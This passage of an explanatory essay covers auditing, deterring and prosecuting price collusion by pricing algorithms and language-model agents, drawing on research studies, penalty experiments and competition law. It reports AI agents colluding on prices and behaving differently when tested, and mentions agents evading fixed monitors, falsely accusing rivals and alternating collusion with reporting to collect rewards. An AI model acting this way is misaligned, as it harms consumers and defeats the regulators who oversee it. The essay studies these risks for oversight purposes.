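An auditor can return a pricing program to an earlier point and see how it would have reacted to a different price, which is impossible with a Libor trader from 2008. Tran and Yu did this by copying a running market and forcing one seller to cut its price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes mapping all of a program's responses.

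In a simple example, two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, and they remember only the previous round. The auditor asks what each seller would charge after each of the nine possible pairs of prices. If the sellers compete, both may charge the low price next, whatever the previous prices were. If they have a cartel at the high price, any price cut leads both to charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. When the auditor maps these responses, almost every path back to the high price passes through the low one.

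Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this bottleneck and two related features in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers. All three correlated with how far profits exceeded the competitive level, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. These correlations are fairly strong, but not strong enough to convict anyone. Unlike a regret test, the method requires no information about costs or demand.

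The researchers' measure misses cartels that punish a price cut forever, because the maps of those cartels contain no route back to the high price. In the three-price game, 28 of the 101 stable outcomes looked competitive on this measure, and 27 of those 28 contained a threat of permanent punishment.

The method may also work poorly for language models. The prices they set can depend on long histories and on notes they wrote to themselves, so a complete map would be too large to build. Most of the models that Tran and Yu tested did not punish price cuts, so the map might show no bottleneck even where prices were high.

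Hartline and colleagues point out that a program can also behave differently when it is being tested, and give Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example. This is a particular worry with the newest language models because they are good at recognising simulations.

### What would an agent gain by confessing?

Leniency gave banks a strong reason to report one another, and Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for agents that trade on a shared platform. The first agent to leave a cartel and hand over its logs would escape any penalty and keep its earnings, and later ones would get less leniency. The proposal also includes bounties for agents that report others, and separate agents that only monitor.

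The paper does not test these proposals. It also describes a more specific scheme by Banerjee, in which the authorities guarantee the income of the first seller to cut its price, but pay only if the others cut theirs to punish it. If the sellers believe the promise, each wants to be the first to cut. The cartel then collapses, in theory without the authorities having to pay.

It is unclear what immunity would be worth to an agent, which has no money of its own and can't go to prison. A reward could still encourage an agent to report a cartel in two ways. A developer could score honest reporting higher during training, which should make later versions of the model more likely to report. Or an operator could tell the agent to maximise a balance, as in Vending-Bench, and the platform could add to that balance when the agent reports a cartel. But the second method depends on the operator's instructions,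 and an operator that profits from a cartel could tell its agent not to report.

Idowu and colleagues raise several other problems. Agents might accuse competitors falsely, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. An operator could replace an agent that has a bad record with a slightly altered copy that has no record. And an agent that drifted into high prices without any plan may be unable to recognise what it did as collusion.

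We also cannot count on agents to report without a reward. Claude Opus 5.5 reported without one in Vaid's experiments, but the agents on OpenAI's message board did not.

The operator therefore looks like a better target for leniency. It pays any fine, it can preserve the logs, and existing rules apply to companies. But it can confess only to what it knows, and a firm whose agent sets thousands of prices a day may never notice that the agent has reached an understanding with a competitor's agent. Leniency might encourage firms to check their agents' logs, particularly if each suspects a competitor is doing the same. It could also discourage them if they think checking would only create evidence against them.

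### Penalties that agents can see coming

A penalty deters a purely self-interested seller if its cost, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, at least equals the gain from colluding. In the Brazilian market, when two firms fix the price at $8, each earns $400 more per round than it would by competing. If a regulator catches them one time in four, the penalty must be at least $1,600 per firm for every round of collusion.

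*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on language models. The models controlled two firms that chose how much of two goods to produce and could collude by taking one good each. Each firm used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms used either the same model or different ones. This appears to be the 2026 study that Lee cites for its finding that a written ban did little.

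The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Under the first, agents maximised profit. Under the second, their instructions also banned collusion. Under the third, a public document called a governance graph set out escalating penalties for a firm that showed signs of dividing the market: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and at worst a suspension. The document also explained how a firm could return to good standing.

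A program checked the quantities for suspicious patterns using fixed statistical rules and no language model. A second program imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Each round, the agents read a notice about their status and how to improve it.

| | No rules | Written ban | Public penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
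| Average collusion rating, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties reduced the average rating in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no consistent effect, and GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the penalties did not work mainly as a distant threat. A regulator that acted this often would intervene in nearly every market it watched. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which gave agents new advice every round.

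The program looked for firms that each specialised in one good, and the collusion rating measured the same thing. Agents could therefore have improved their rating by avoiding that pattern while restricting competition in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed limits. They also tested only markets with two firms, where the authorities could see every quantity and deduct a fine immediately, whereas bank regulators took years to do either.

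Idowu and colleagues describe other penalties that would make no sense for a person, such as limiting how far ahead an agent can plan or cutting off its access to shared memory. But these would apply only to a particular copy of a model, which the operator could replace, so a fine on the operator is harder to escape.

### Who answers for an agent's agreement?

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in the AI agents sector in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. The opinion quotes the European Commission's view that agents are "not directly controlled by a human". At the time, services that let an agent handle a purchase were not yet available in France.

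That lack of direct control does not excuse the company that uses the agent. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for what its pricing algorithm does, much as it is for what an employee does. If two shops' agents agreed on a minimum price in writing, the shops would probably be liable, although a court would have to decide whether an agent's message counts as its owner's agreement.

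The developer's position is less clear. The Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026, which means many competitors will be using agents from the same developer. Supplying competitors doesn't by itself make the developer part of a cartel, but the developer may hold records of both sides of a conversation, which could make it a valuable witness.

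Hartline, Long and Zhang explain that U.S. federal law does not prohibit tacit collusion by itself. They quote a 1988 case in which Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A regret test would be one answer, but lawmakers would have to make failing it illegal.

American authorities have concentrated on software that competitors share. When the Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, Attorney General Merrick Garland said, "Using software as the sharing mechanism does not immunize this scheme." San Francisco banned rent-setting algorithms that year, and a California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that competitors share in any industry. Neither the lawsuit nor these laws would clearly cover two shops whose separate agents had learned to match each other's prices.

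British and EU law also covers "concerted practices", which need not amount to an agreement. The British bond traders' exchanges of information are an example. An owner could break the law in the same way if its agent told a competitor's agent about its pricing plans, even if neither agent promised anything. As in the United States, merely adapting to a competitor's published prices is generally legal.

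A firm's knowledge can matter too. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message about limiting their discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they had distanced themselves from the message or had other evidence to the contrary. Proof that the message was sent was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew of it. The case did not involve AI agents, and the court did not decide whether a firm knows what only its agent has read.

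Criminal cases would probably be harder still. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues that antitrust law depends on proving intent and agreement, neither of which fits a program that reaches high prices by maximising profit. British courts spent ten years on the dispute over what Libor submitters believed, even though those defendants could give evidence about their own opinions.

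No competition authority appears to have proved a case in which AI agents formed a cartel by themselves. In the best-known British case about pricing software, which the CMA decided in 2016, two sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry out the agreement, which their emails helped to prove.
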